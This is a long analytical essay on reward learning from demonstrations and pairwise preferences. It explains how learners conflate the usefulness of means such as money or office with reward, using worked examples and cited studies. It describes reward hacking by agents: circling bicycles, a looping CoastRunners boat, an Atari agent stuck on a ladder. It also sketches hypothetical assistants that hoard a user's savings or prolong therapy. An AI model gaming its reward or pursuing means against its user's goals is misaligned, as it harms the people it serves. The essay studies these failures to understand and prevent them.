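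Thorstad's objections weaken forecasts about AI more than they weaken the case for caution about human motives. When a learner sees someone seeking a higher salary, the possibility that she wants the money for other goals is reason enough for caution, and Thorstad grants that money would often help with those goals. But his objections show that the learner can't work out from a theorem how many people will seek money or office as a means to other goals, because that depends on what people actually want and what they would have to give up.

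Tarsney thinks the theorems give only limited support to the idea that power is a convergent instrumental goal, because they rest on substantial assumptions about agents' goals or circumstances. He defends part of the idea by proving that if a resource expands what an agent can bring about in every direction, practically any agent that maximises expected utility will choose it, and will accept some small sacrifice or risk to get it. He suggests money as an approximate example. So Mara's effort to stand for office isn't, by itself, a sign that she wants office as an end.

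But he also proves that positions can't always be ranked by power without some knowledge of the agent's goals. Suppose a person faces ten possible outcomes. One position lets her rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets her raise the probability of any one to a quarter and leaves the rest at a twelfth each. If she would be content with nine of the ten, the first position is better, because she can rule out the tenth and be certain to be content, while the second gives her a chance of eleven in twelve. If only one outcome would please her, the second is better, because it gives her a one in four chance of getting it, compared with one in nine from the first.

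Real people's goals cluster around such things as a home, children, health, friends and interesting work, rather than being a random draw from all possible goals. Most of these cost money, so a random draw might understate how widely people want it. Far fewer require a seat on the council, and holding office takes up evenings that a person could spend with her children. Tarsney observes that where many agents compete, pursuing power usually carries large risks and rules out some attractive options, such as a quiet private life. He thinks convergence may predict relatively little in such a world.

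The learner therefore needs empirical knowledge of what people want and what they expect power to do for them. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the methods that economists and computer scientists use to infer preferences from sequences of choices. Both groups assume that people choose according to how they believe their actions will affect later events. If the learner overlooks one of the uses of holding office, it will repeat the mistake it made about Mara when it assumed that anyone could build a clinic.

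### What a bid for office is worth as evidence

Suppose that 5% of people have a terminal desire for power and that 90% of them seek office, while 60% of everyone else seek office because of what it would let them do. Then only about 7% of the people seeking office would have a terminal desire for power. These starting numbers are invented, and laboratory experiments offer better evidence of how common the desire is.

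In a town of 1,000 people, 50 have the terminal desire and 45 of them seek office. Of the other 950, 570 do. The chance that a given office-seeker has the terminal desire is therefore

45 / (45 + 570) ≈ 7%

Before she stood for office, the chance was 5%, so the learner has gained almost no information from her decision to stand. The strength of this evidence depends on the ratio of the two rates, 0.9 to 0.6, which is only 1.5. The more useful office is to people in general, the closer this ratio comes to 1.

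Now suppose that the learner underrates the uses of office. It may not know that a councillor can get a road repaired or a school kept open, so it assumes that only one in ten people without the terminal desire would bother to stand. It then expects 95 such candidates instead of 570, and works out the chance as

45 / (45 + 95) ≈ 32%

The error comes entirely from a poor model of what power is useful for. The arithmetic and the starting estimate of 5% are both correct.

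A large collection of records does not by itself correct this mistake. Suppose 615 of a town's 1,000 people seek office, and the learner drops its starting estimate and uses that number to infer what share of the town has a terminal desire for power. If it correctly assumes that six in ten of the people without that desire would seek office anyway, it infers 5%, which is the true share. If it assumes that only one in ten would, it infers 64%, because it can't otherwise account for so many candidates.

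| Learner's estimate of how many of the others seek office | Chance that an office-seeker has the terminal desire, starting from 5% | Share of the town with the desire, inferred from pooled records |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (correct) | 7% | 5% |
| 50% | 9% | 29% |
| 10% | 32% | 64% |

The middle row is the most worrying because a modest error about the uses of office makes the estimate from pooled records nearly six times too high, though it hardly matters if the learner keeps its starting estimate. Watching a million people instead of a thousand wouldn't help. About 61.5% of them would still seek office, and the learner would only become more confident of its wrong answer. It can't work out from that one percentage both how many people have the terminal desire and how many of the rest have a use for office.

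### One reward function for a hundred people

The learner described so far models differences between people. Many methods instead fit a single reward function to everyone's records, and this creates a further problem. The following example is an illustration, not a published result.

A hundred people each earn some money and spend it on a different project. One restores a boat, another pays for a sister's operation, and another takes a year off to learn the cello. Each person values their own project at 10 and money itself at 0. A learner fits one reward function to all hundred records, with one value for earning the money and a separate value for each project. The function accounts for each person's effort only if its values for the money and that person's project add up to 10.

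Many reward functions satisfy this. The learner could set money at 0 and every project at 10, which at least puts the reward in the right place, or it could set money at 10 and every project at 0. Without some further preference, it has no reason to choose one over the other, just as it had no reason to choose between the office and the clinic when it watched only Mara.

Engineers usually add such a preference because a model with many large numbers tends to fit chance patterns in the data. A common method is to penalise the sum of the squares of all the numbers. Setting a hundred projects at 10 each gives a penalty of 100 × 10² = 10,000, while setting money at 10 and everything else at 0 gives 100. The smallest penalty, about 99, comes from setting money at about 9.9 and each project at about 0.1. Penalising the number of things that have any reward gives nearly the same result, since rewarding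 money adds one thing to the count and rewarding the projects adds a hundred.

With data from one person, a preference for simpler explanations doesn't favour either money or the person's project as the final goal. With records pooled from a hundred people, it favours money, because money appears in every record and each project appears in only one. The learner therefore infers that all hundred people want money for its own sake and hardly care what they do with it.

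The fact that people all spend their money is some evidence that they don't want it for itself, and some learners would detect this. If the learner assigned a reward for every year a person held her money, keeping it would score higher than spending it, which wouldn't fit the records of people spending it. But the learner in the example assigns a single reward for earning the money, and spending it later doesn't reduce that reward. Influence often doesn't provide even this evidence, because a person can use her influence without using it up.

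Fitting a separate reward function to each person removes the advantage that money gets from being common. In the boat restorer's record, one means and one end each appear once. With the same penalty on squares, the learner now assigns 5 to money and 5 to the boat, instead of 9.9 and 0.1. This is a considerable improvement, but the means and the end are tied again, and the learner still needs information about what money is used for to break the tie.

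Several methods can fit more than one reward function. *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) presents a method for records that come from people pursuing different goals, as they often do. It infers the reward functions for all the tasks jointly. In a small grid world, this method could imitate a new task after one demonstration, while simpler methods that handle each task separately needed hundreds. In *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) give the learner prior assumptions about how closely different people's goals are related. They report that it can then learn from several people while telling their goals apart, and suggest using the method to study the intrinsic motivations of subjects in experiments.

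These methods are harder to use when nobody has labelled the records. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of motorway drivers, whose style changes before, during and after a merge as if each stage had its own reward function. The learner must infer which reward function goes with each stretch of driving, and the number of reward functions may be unknown. With the hundred savers, it would have to group the years of earning with the boat instead of treating them as a separate project of getting rich.

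Sharing information between people can also bring the original mistake back. *Meta Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Reward Sharing for Human Motion Analysis* (2017) assumes that a person has a baseline reward function for all her tasks, and that the reward for each task is a variation on it. The method penalizes variations that move away from the baseline. This is sensible for human movement, where the same body performs every task. If it were applied to the savers, with a person in place of each task, it would favor a baseline that rewards money, because that baseline fits every record without any variation.

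Pooling works much better when the learner is given each person's goal. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning, which drew on 110 million trips in Google Maps and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. A navigation service has each traveller's destination. If it had to infer destinations from the roads alone, it might conclude that people value motorways for their own sake, because motorways appear in a great many trips and any one front door appears in very few.

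Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024) used this advantage in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*. They gave the learner the reward for each task, such as closing a drawer, and had it infer only a shared reward for how a robot arm should behave during any task, such as moving at a certain speed. A new arm trained on a shared reward learned from one kind of task reached 82 to 93% of the target speed on that kind, but only 20 to 50% on others. Learning from a wide variety of tasks produced a shared reward that transferred to other tasks.

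If the learner were told that each saver valued her project at 10, the projects would explain all the saving, and the learner would correctly assign money itself a value of 0. But the learner isn't told people's goals, and without them, a variety of projects doesn't prevent the mistake. Variety helped Glazer and colleagues because a habit peculiar to drawers doesn't appear when the arm presses a button. Money appears whatever the project, so adding a hundred people with different projects would only give the learner two hundred records with money in them. It would learn more from one person who kept earning after money was no longer useful to her.

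## Evidence from comparisons between two courses of action

A learner can show someone two courses of events and ask which she prefers, rather than waiting to see whether she keeps earning money she no longer needs. Engineers train many systems on answers like these, from simulated robots to chatbots.

Watching a person shows only what she did, but when she compares two courses of events, she also sees how each turned out, so her answer gives some evidence of whether the outcome suited her. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) suggest in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that this may make it easier to separate people's goals from their beliefs. The learner can also ask about situations that rarely occur, such as an office that doesn't help its holder achieve anything else.

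### Fitting a reward to choices

The usual method adjusts the rewards until the logistic formula P(A over B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)) fits the recorded choices. Engineers measure the misfit by the loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the formula gives to the actual choice. The loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, for a learner that gives every choice a probability of one half, and 0 for one that predicts every choice correctly with complete confidence.

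The logistic curve describes how noisy people's choices are. There are at least three accounts of the quantity inside it, which represents what people are judging.

### Three accounts of what people judge by

Most work assumes that people judge a stretch of behavior by its partial return, the sum of the rewards within it. Under this assumption, what might happen after the stretch ends doesn't affect their judgment.

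Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge by regret, which measures how far the decisions in a stretch fall short of the best ones available. The regret of a single step is

V*(s) − Q*(s, a)

where V*(s) is the most a person can expect from state s, and Q*(s, a) is what she can expect if she takes action a there and acts as well as possible afterwards. The best action therefore has a regret of 0. Researchers also call the negative of regret the advantage, and its sum over a stretch the cumulative advantage.

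Marklund and Van Roy proposed bootstrapped return, which adds the person's estimate of the future to the rewards inside the stretch:

r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + V(s_T)

Here s_T is the state at the end of the stretch. V is what the person believes the rest will be worth, and that belief may be wrong.

The example of Mara's town shows how much depends on which account is true. Suppose she can either enter one last election or spend the season by the sea, which is worth 1 to her. The learner shows her two stretches, a campaign that ends on the day she takes office and a holiday that ends on the beach. As before, campaigning has a reward of −2, the clinic is worth 10 to her, and office is worth nothing in itself. The best she can expect at the outset is 8, so the campaign has no regret and the holiday has a regret of 8 − 1 = 7.

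| What Mara judges by | Score of the campaign | Score of the holiday | Chance that she picks the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward inside the stretch (partial return) | −2 | 1 | 5% |
| Distance from the best decision (negative regret) | 0 | −7 | 99.9% |
| Reward inside the stretch plus expected future (bootstrapped return) | 8 | 1 | 99.9% |

Edith wants office and doesn't care about clinics, so she gets her 10 on the day she takes office, which is inside the stretch. If she likes the sea as much as Mara does, she picks the campaign 99.9% of the time on all three accounts.

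If people judged by partial return, this one question would nearly settle whether someone wants office for itself. The stretch ends before Mara gains anything from office, so it would attract only someone who likes office for itself, and Mara would usually choose the beach. On the other two accounts, she looks past the end of the stretch to the clinic and answers exactly as Edith does. A learner that still assumes partial return then has to explain why a tedious campaign beats a pleasant holiday by 7 points, and it can do so only by assigning reward to taking office.

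### Usefulness learned as reward

Marklund and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Their learner has one reward number per state and assumes that people judge by partial return, when they actually judge by bootstrapped return. Each comparison is between two single steps from the same starting state. Any two states are linked by a chain of these comparisons, each between a step to one state in the chain and a step to the next. With unlimited data, the learned reward then equals the value function plus a constant.

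In the proof, both steps begin in the same state, so its reward cancels. This leaves the difference in value between their end states on the person's side, and the difference in learned reward between those end states on the learner's side. The learner can match her choice probabilities only by making the two differences equal, and the chain of comparisons extends this equality to every pair of states.

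Ruth's choices at the hospital show the error. For the learner, she compares another year as a nurse with a move to the manager's post, and then another year as manager with a move to the ward with its new rota. The three states have values of 7.2, 8 and 10, so the gaps are 0.8 and 2. One year's discounting, which the theorem leaves out, reduces them to 0.72 and 1.8. Ruth therefore picks the manager's post over nursing about 67% of the time, and the new rota over the manager's post about 86% of the time. If the learner sets nursing at 0, it must give the manager's post 0.72 and the new rota 2.52.

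Apart from the discounting and a constant, these are the rewards that complete conflation would give Ruth, with the tedious manager's post above nursing.

Marklund and Van Roy point to some sign of this outside the theory, in 2017 experiments by Paul Christiano and colleagues, who popularised the partial-return method. The rewards the system learned in those experiments tended to reflect future rewards.

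Longer stretches change the error. Marklund and colleagues note that the learner then recovers a mixture of reward and value, because more of what people care about happens before the stretch ends. If the stretch runs from Mara's campaign to the opening of the clinic, nothing of value remains outside it, so partial return and bootstrapped return agree. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) asks people to compare whole courses of behaviour rather than short pieces, to limit the damage from wrong assumptions about how people choose.

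For Mara, this replaces one problem with another. From her answer about the whole story, the learner can infer that the campaign, office and clinic are together worth 8, but it had already inferred that from watching her stand for office. Whole careers are also hard to compare. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) make this point about driving in *SP3O*, where few people could sensibly judge between two trips that each last hours.

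### How people answer in practice

The theorem matters only if people consider what happens after the stretch ends. Knox and colleagues tested this with a game in which a delivery van crosses a ten-by-ten grid. They recruited subjects through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them the rules, with scores given in dollars. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50. Each move cost $1 on an ordinary road and $2 on brick. A coin added $1 and a roadblock subtracted $1. Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short drives. The researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, including anyone who preferred hitting a sheep to missing it, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

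Regret predicted the answers better than partial return did, with a loss of 0.57 against 0.62. A learner that always gives each option a 50% probability has a loss of 0.69. The differences are modest, since a loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving each actual choice a probability of about 57%, and 0.62 corresponds to about 54%. Some of the remaining loss was unavoidable, because subjects could answer that two drives were equally good, and no model can get below 0.69 on such an answer.

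In a more telling test, Knox and colleagues took one group of pairs in which one drive earned exactly one dollar less than the other during the stretch, and another group in which the difference was exactly two dollars. Within each group, subjects leaned towards whichever drive had done more to improve the van's prospects, with a correlation of at least 0.3, although partial return predicts the same answer for every pair. So the value of where a stretch leads affects people's choices independently of what happens in it.

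The researchers had taught the subjects what every reward was, and the subjects understood how the van moved. The study therefore shows how people use rewards and expectations they already have. It would be surprising if people ignored the future when judging careers, where it matters more, but they have not been taught the dollar value of career outcomes such as being a minister.

The wording of the question has some effect on people's answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of delivery game and asked one group "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" That group's answers were closer to partial return than those of a group asked simply which path they preferred. The shift was small but statistically significant, with nine subjects in each group. Asking which path reflected better decision-making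 produced no significant shift towards regret in that experiment, perhaps because people already lean towards regret. In another experiment, regret matched the preferences of untrained subjects more closely than partial return matched those of subjects trained to use it.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest combining answers to different questions. In their example, winning the lottery is a better outcome than losing, but buying the ticket was still a bad decision, and a learner can infer more from both judgments than from either alone. This method should help distinguish Mara from Edith. Mara picks the campaign when asked which stretch she would choose, but she should pick the beach when asked which she would enjoy more while it lasted. Edith should pick the campaign both times. But this relies on Mara being able to set aside what office is for when she imagines taking it, and a small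 shift in a game about vans is weak evidence that she can.

People's choices also depend on whose future they have in mind. The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best decision, which Assmus and colleagues think is often unrealistic. Their method instead assumes that people add up the rewards they see, plus a noisy estimate of how the agent they are watching will do if it keeps behaving the same way. If Mara watches a film of an idle mayor taking office, she may expect no clinic and choose the beach. A learner that knew only that the film ended in office could mistake her choice for indifference to clinics.

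Their system also uses the comparisons to adjust behaviour directly, without fitting a reward function. Because it has no list of ends, it can't record office as one, but it also can't be used to find out what Mara wants.

### When the mistake leaves behaviour unchanged

A learner can learn the wrong quantity and still give the right advice. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) studied the case where people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by partial return. The numbers it learns then approximate the advantage of each action. For Mara, the exact advantages are 0 for standing, −7 for going to the sea and 0 for building the clinic.

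Knox and colleagues proved that using the exact advantages as rewards leaves the best policies unchanged. In every state the best action scores 0 and all other actions score less, so no course of action can total more than 0, and the only way to reach 0 is to take a best action every time. Potential shaping gives the same reward when each state's potential is its value. A system that made this mistake with the exact advantages would still send Mara to the town hall and have her build the clinic.

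This result and the theorem of Marklund and colleagues can both hold for the same answers. When two single steps start in the same state and their outcomes are certain, regret and bootstrapped return predict identical choices, since they differ only by the value of the starting state. The results differ because of the form of the learned reward. A learner with one number per state has to include the usefulness of the manager's post in the reward for holding it. A learner with a separate number for each action can fit Ruth's answers without any bonus for being in charge, using 0 for accepting the post, −0.72 for declining it, 0 for pushing the rota through and −1.8 for keeping things as they are.

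Ruth's answers don't force the learner to choose those numbers, though. When comparisons share a starting state, the learner can add any constant to the numbers for all the actions available there. It could add 5 to both of the manager's actions and fit her answers equally well, but it would then assign a large extra reward to every year in the post.

Approximation causes similar trouble. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 trials in 90 small grid worlds, with simulated choices based on regret. They compared two systems that used the learned advantages differently. One treated them as rewards to add up over time, and the other took the action with the highest advantage in each state. The two did equally well in 1,005 trials. In the other 75, the researchers expected the result to depend on loops, which are courses of action that return to where they began. A system that adds up rewards will go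 round a loop for ever if the loop's learned advantages total even slightly more than 0, and it will head for the end of the task if every loop's total is below 0. The system they expected to do better did so in 73 of the 75 trials.

Another term in office is a loop of this kind. For a reformer whose work is done, its exact advantage might be slightly negative, and a small error could make the estimated advantage positive.

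Knox and colleagues found that they could reduce such errors by including steps after the end of a task, each with a reward of 0. They still warn against relying on partial return, because a bias towards or against ending the task often remained. Even so, their result is good evidence that the mistake doesn't always do harm, and it helps explain why methods based on a poor account of human choice have worked so well.

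It is less helpful for finding out what people want, since Edith's advantages in the town are the same as Mara's, number for number.

### Fitting reward and value separately

Marklund and Van Roy's remedy is to fit two functions at once, a reward for what happens inside a stretch and a value for the state in which it ends. The probability of choosing A over B becomes

σ([R(A) + V(end of A)] − [R(B) + V(end of B)])

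and the learner adjusts both r and V until the formula fits the recorded choices. They give the example of chess. Someone who only wants to win will often prefer a sequence of moves that captures the opponent's queen. The learner should put the capture into V, because it makes winning likelier, and keep the reward for the win.

The justification for the method uses two axioms about a person's preferences. Under the first, some reward function describes how she ranks entire unending futures, including gambles between them. She prefers the future with the higher long-run average reward and, if the averages are equal, the one with more reward along the way.

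The second axiom connects short stretches to those long futures. It requires the person to have a single picture of how things continue, made up of a way of acting and a set of beliefs about what actions lead to. She prefers one stretch to another exactly when she prefers the whole future she pictures for it. In this picture, the share of time spent in each state must eventually be the same, whichever stretch came first.

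From these axioms they prove that some pair of functions r and V describes all her preferences between short stretches, and that the r in any such pair also ranks unending futures as she does. Her beliefs can change r only by adding a constant, because the imagined future has the same average reward after every stretch. Subtracting that average shifts all rewards equally, which doesn't change the ranking of unending futures. Everything else that depends on her beliefs goes into V.

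The method can therefore tolerate false beliefs. Suppose Mara thinks that the mayor can build a clinic, but the county has taken over that power and the learner has this information. She still picks the campaign over the beach. A learner that assumes she judges by regret and has the same information it does can explain her choice only by giving office a large reward. A learner that fits V separately from reward can assign her a mistaken V of 10 for being in office and still correctly assign a reward of 0 to office itself. This is useful for studying the pursuit of power because many people overestimate what a position will let them do.

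Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on two simulated people who want a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid and stay there. One knows that the walls are solid. The other believes that the robot can leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side, and so overvalues the other corners. The two gave different answers when comparing short random walks, but the method recovered the same reward from each. When the two walks in each pair ended in different places, the method needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Collecting that many comparisons for this 25-square grid would take 300 people making 50 each.

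Multiplying one person's values by two, four and eight while leaving the rewards unchanged slowed learning considerably. This is discouraging for the study of power, since office and money have large value and any reward from them may be small. Learning was faster when both stretches in a pair ended in the same state, because the value terms then cancel and the answer depends only on the rewards within the stretches.

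The simulated people chose exactly as the learner assumed, so the experiment doesn't test whether real people choose that way. Marklund and Van Roy also worked out what happens when the learner assumes the wrong account of how people choose. The table shows whether the learned reward ranks courses of action in the same order as the person does, given unlimited data of the right kind.

| How the person judges | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
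|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, with true beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The bootstrapped return assumption is at least as good as the alternatives in every row. It includes partial return as the special case where V is zero everywhere. The rows for regret are less reassuring than they look, because a "yes" there requires only the right ranking in the actual setting, and Mara and Edith share that ranking.

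### Comparisons that could separate Mara from Edith

The separate fit works only if the data contain the right pairs. Suppose every pair starts with Mara at home before the election. She scores the campaign at −2 + 10 = 8, counting the clinic to come, and Edith scores it at 8 + 0 = 8. If the stretch continues until the clinic opens, both women still score it at 8, and both score the beach at 1. Comparisons that all start there cannot distinguish the two women, and the same is true in any setting where the result of each action is certain. A learner that offers people only the choices available in their current situation learns little more than it would by watching them.

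Comparing stretches of behaviour with different starting points can supply the missing information. Suppose the first stretch is the campaign, ending as the winner takes office, and the second begins with her already in office and ends with the clinic open and her term over. Mara scores these at 8 and 10, so she picks the second about 88% of the time. Edith scores them at 8 and 0, so she almost always picks the first. Cao and colleagues showed that behaviour in one setting leaves the value of every state undetermined, and comparisons between different starting points give direct evidence about those values.

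This works only if people judge by bootstrapped return. If they judge by regret, both stretches consist of perfect decisions, so neither woman has a preference. The delivery game doesn't show which account is right, because the main analysis by Knox and colleagues combined the values of the starting and ending states into one number. A study that varied the two values independently would be very useful.

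Pairs of stories with the same ending are perhaps the most promising. The learner might describe a woman who wins office, loses it to a court ruling before she has done anything with it, and returns to her old job. In the second story, she never leaves that job. Both stories lead to the same future, so Mara should consider the campaign a waste, while Edith should value the short time in office. The stories would also have to match in pay, prestige and personal freedom, or the learner would attribute the reward for a good salary to holding office.

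Even then, people may not answer as the model requires. Bootstrapped return counts usefulness only at the end of a stretch, so an office that has led to nothing by then should get no credit for what it might have led to. Someone who has treated promotion as good news for twenty years may respond to the word "elected" and choose that story, even though she can see how it ends. The learner would then assign a reward to office itself, when she was only responding to what office usually leads to.

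The axiom linking short and long preferences also fits careers poorly as it stands. It requires the effects of every stretch to fade, but a clinic may stand for fifty years, a bankrupting campaign may shape the rest of a life, and lives end. Marklund and Van Roy fix a related failure by adding an imaginary state and action to the model. A similar device could probably handle lasting effects by giving each situation an imaginary exit, with a value equal to what the person expects the future from that point to be worth.

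The assumption that the future depends only on the state in which a stretch ends is harder to repair. Two women may both end up as mayor, one owing favours to local builders and the other owing nobody. If the learner's description of the state leaves out the favours, the learner will misjudge what office is worth to each woman, and may attribute the difference to how much they enjoyed getting there. Marklund and Van Roy acknowledge a similar difficulty with rewards, since they assume that everything a person cares about appears in the observed state. That state might omit the pleasure of being obeyed, for example.

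Under both axioms, a person's reward function also never changes, which conflicts with Mill's view that a means can become an end. If Mill was right, a thirty-year-old woman comparing two careers has to decide whether to count the pleasure she would take in command at sixty, a pleasure she doesn't yet feel and may not want to acquire. If she counts it, her answers will suggest that she already wants command for its own sake.

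## What happens when a system acts on the mistake

A learner can mistake usefulness for reward and still behave well, as Knox and colleagues found when they treated exact advantages as rewards. But in a small example that Marklund and colleagues built, a mostly correct reward function leads a system to the worst behaviour available.

### A small error and the worst policy

The example has three states. The common state has a reward of 0, the means has −1, and the end has a large reward, M. A system in the common state can stay there or try to move to the means, but each attempt succeeds only with a small probability, ε. From the means, it can stay or move to the end, and that move always succeeds. One step after reaching the end, it always returns to the common state.

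Nora, the one of the hundred savers who wanted a year off to learn the cello, could be in this position. Each step lasts a year. In the common state, she is working and hasn't saved enough. At the means, she has the money in the bank and worries slightly about looking after it. At the end, she spends it all on a year with the cello, which is worth 20 to her, and then starts again from nothing. Each year of saving gives her a 1 in 15 chance of reaching her target, so it takes her fifteen years on average.

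Marklund and colleagues judge a policy by its average reward per step over an endless future, with no discounting. If Nora spends the money whenever she has it, a round takes 17 years on average: fifteen years of saving, one year with the money and one year off. Her total reward for the round is −1 + 20 = 19, or 19/17 ≈ 1.12 a year, which is the best she can do. If she reaches her target and never spends the money, her average falls to −1, the lowest of any policy.

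Without discounting, the value function has to measure how far ahead of the average a person is when she starts from a given state. If the common state has value 0, the year off is worth 20 − 1.12 = 18.88, because it brings 20 and returns Nora to the common state but takes up a year in which she would have collected 1.12 on average. Having the money comes one step earlier. It brings −1 and takes up another average year, so its value is 18.88 − 1 − 1.12 = 16.76. Having the money is the state Nora likes least, but it is worth nearly as much as the year off she is saving for.

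The degree of conflation, β, measures how much of this value the learner has mixed into the reward:

r̂(s) = (1 − β) × r(s) + β × V(s)

Here r is the true reward, V is the value and r̂ is the learned reward. A β of 0 means no mistake, and a β of 1 means complete conflation. The definition also allows the learner to multiply all its rewards by a positive number or add a constant, since neither changes which policy has the highest average. For Nora, the learned rewards are

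having the money: −(1 − β) + 16.76β = −1 + 17.76β

the year off: 20(1 − β) + 18.88β = 20 − 1.12β

The common state stays at 0. The system then compares two learned averages. The average for spending is the sum of these two rewards divided by 17, and the average for never spending is the reward for having the money.

| Degree of conflation | Learned reward for having the money | Learned reward for the year off | Learned average if she spends | Learned average if she never spends | True average of the policy the system picks |
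|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 20 | 1.12 | −1 | 1.12 |
| 0.10 | 0.78 | 19.89 | 1.22 | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| 0.15 | 1.66 | 19.83 | 1.26 | 1.66 | −1 |
| 1 | 16.76 | 18.88 | 2.10 | 16.76 | −1 |

The two learned averages are equal at a β of about 0.126. Just below that, the system helps Nora take her year off, and just above it, the system keeps her money in the bank forever. At 0.15, the learned reward for the year off is still about twelve times the reward for having the money, so anyone who inspected the two numbers would probably think the learner had understood her. But the system still keeps the money in the bank, because Nora can have it there every year and can take the year off only once in 17 years.

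The theorem of Marklund and colleagues generalises this. For any degree of conflation β above zero, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that is best under a reward with at least that much conflation has a true average of −1. Their proof shows that ε below β/3 and M above 9/β² are enough. These conditions are stricter than necessary. If the end is worth 1,000 and the chance of leaving the common state is 1 in 1,000, the system already goes wrong at a β of about 0.002.

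A learner can reach complete conflation by fitting one reward per state to single-step comparisons. This mistake needs hardly any special conditions to ruin a plan. When the chance is 1 in 15, it ruins Nora's plan whenever the year off is worth more than about 1.08. If the year off were worth less than 1, saving for it wouldn't be worth the worry.

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make a setting fragile in this way. It has high-reward states that a person cannot visit often, and high-value states that she can visit often but that bring much less reward than her average. In a talk on the work, they compared ends worth 3 and 20, with chances of reaching them of 1 in 5 and 1 in 15. For an end worth 20, the tipping point is about 0.29 with the better chance and 0.13 with the worse one. For an end worth 3, it is about 0.61 and 0.43, so a learner can tolerate a fairly large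 error when ends are modest and easy to reach.

They prove the theorem only for this three-state example and leave a general version to future work. They expect that real learned rewards will rarely be an exact mixture of reward and value, but that anticipated rewards will still influence them heavily.

### Bicycles, boats and ladders

Engineers had seen systems get stuck on a means long before anyone proved a theorem about it. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2021), in *Policy invariant explicit shaping*, quote the result that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.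 It collected the reward again on the part of each lap that took it towards the goal. A matching penalty for riding away would have cancelled that reward. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of this kind to bonuses that do not follow the potential-shaping formula.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar case in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people understand that the aim is to finish the race, but the score comes from hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's agent found a lagoon where it could circle, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more on average than human players. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy.

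People wrote both rewards by hand. The two cases are good evidence of what reinforcement learning does with a repeatable reward for progress, but they don't show that a learner would create such a reward by itself.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) comes closest to showing this. The researchers trained agents on nine Atari games without giving them the score. The agents learned from recordings of an expert and from a reward fitted to as many as 6,800 comparisons between clips lasting about 1.7 seconds. The researchers then froze the learned reward from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent's learned reward rose while its real score collapsed, and it did much worse than agents trained while comparisons were still coming in.

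In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must use a ladder to get to a key. Marklund and colleagues report that their agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In Private Eye, it walked back and forth under a window where a suspect was hiding. They interpret both as cases where the agent was rewarded for a means to a goal. In *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes, Van Roy (2025) attributes the ladder behavior to people's comparisons, which reflected what they expected to happen next.

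That explanation of the ladder is doubtful. Most of the experiments by Ibarz and colleagues used a simulated annotator that compared clips by the game's own score, and the frozen rewards seem to have come from those runs. Such an annotator ignores anything that would happen after a clip ends. Ibarz and colleagues blame imprecise timing instead. Comparisons show only which clip was better, not exactly which moment earned the points, so moments just before the agent gets the key may receive some of the credit. The agent is then rewarded for almost having the key.

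The runs with human annotators are better evidence that people's judgments can cause the mistake. In Pong and Breakout, a player has to hit a ball to score. The human annotator prioritized hitting the ball over scoring, and the resulting reward sometimes made it worth dropping the ball to get an easy hit when play restarted. The researchers had told their annotators to judge only the outcome visible in the clip.

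### An assistant that never spends

Suppose Nora has an assistant that manages her savings and plans her working life, and that its learned reward has a β of 0.15. When she reaches her target, it advises her to wait another year, and it repeats this advice every year after that. If she asks for ways to earn more, it will help her as long as she saves the extra money.

She could overrule it. Ibarz and colleagues found that agents kept exploiting the learned reward only when the feedback was frozen, because an annotator who is still giving feedback can mark down useless behavior. Van Roy makes a similar point with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. A genie unsure what the king wanted could have asked whether he meant his food as well.

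The mistake is likely to take longer to correct with money than in a video game. An agent stuck on a ladder is visibly stuck within a minute, but "wait another year" is often sensible advice, and Nora may follow it for ten years before she sees that something is wrong. Fixing one instance of the mistake may also leave others. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that treats compulsive behaviour by having patients resist the urge for a minute, then for longer. If its reward favours these short successes, it may keep producing them and never cure anyone, since a cured patient leaves. Its provider would presumably notice and patch the problem, but the therapist might then fix on another intermediate step. Similarly, if Nora's provider capped her cash savings, the assistant might start accumulating shares.

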